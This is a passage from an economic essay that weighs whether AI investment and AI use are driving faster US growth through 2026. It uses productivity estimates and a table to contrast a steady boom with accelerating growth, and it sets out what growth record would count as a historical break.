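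Investment adds to a year's growth only if it rises from the year before. If the four companies spent $725 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to that year's growth. To add as much as they did the year before, they would have to spend more than $1 trillion. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for a few years, but it can continue to do so only if the finished data centres earn enough to pay for ever larger ones.

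The gain from using AI is harder to measure. According to the older figures that Narayanan cites, people used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it makes them 30 percent more productive in those hours, it raises productivity across the economy by 0.15 to 1 percent. Spread over the roughly three years in which people adopted the technology, this would add 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year.

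People use AI more now, so the true figure may be higher. To account for an extra 0.7 percentage points a year for three years, people would have to use AI for about 7 percent of working hours, with the same 30 percent gain. That is plausible, but it would explain only the later part of an improvement that began in 2019. Some of the benefit may also not show up in the figures while firms reorganise, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

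On these numbers, building AI probably added more to American growth in 2026 than using it did. Steam, electricity and computing also needed heavy investment before they brought large economic gains, so this pattern fits a normal technology boom. It also fits the early stage of an acceleration, when companies would have to build the computers before AI could do much of the work.

### What would count as a break in the record

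A steady boom and an accelerating economy can look alike for several years. In the next table, the boom raises growth to 3 percent and keeps it there. The accelerating economy starts at 2.2 percent, and its growth rate rises by a fifth each year.

| Year | Growth, boom | Growth, acceleration | Total growth so far, boom | Total growth so far, acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3% | 2% |
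| 2 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 13% | 12% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 19% | 24% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 27% | 42% |

For the first four years, the accelerating economy is the smaller of the two. In year 4 their growth rates differ by less than a percentage point, while American quarterly growth ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 percent in 2025 and 2026. The figures through 2026 show that explosive growth has not already begun in the United States, but they provide very little evidence about which of these two paths the country is on.

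American income per person would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year for about ten years to show a clear break from past growth. That period should start in a year of normal employment and exclude major wars, so that recoveries and wartime booms do not qualify. The fastest long stretch of growth in Jones's figures is 2.5 percent a year, from 1950 to 1973. Ten years at that rate raise income by 28 percent, while ten years at 4 percent raise it by 48 percent. With population growing by half a percent a year, total GDP would have to grow by about 4.5 percent a year throughout the decade, slightly faster than it grew in the third quarter of 2026.

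A smaller rise would take longer to show up in GDP. A decade of 3 percent annual growth in income per person would be within the range of past booms, but 25 years of it would more than double incomes and would have no precedent in the American record.

Either result would show that growth had departed from the 2 percent record, but not that it was self-reinforcing, because a one-time rise to 4 percent would look the same for the first ten years. To distinguish self-reinforcing growth from a one-time rise, economists would have to see growth rise again in the following decade, to 6 or 8 percent, without a new invention to explain it.
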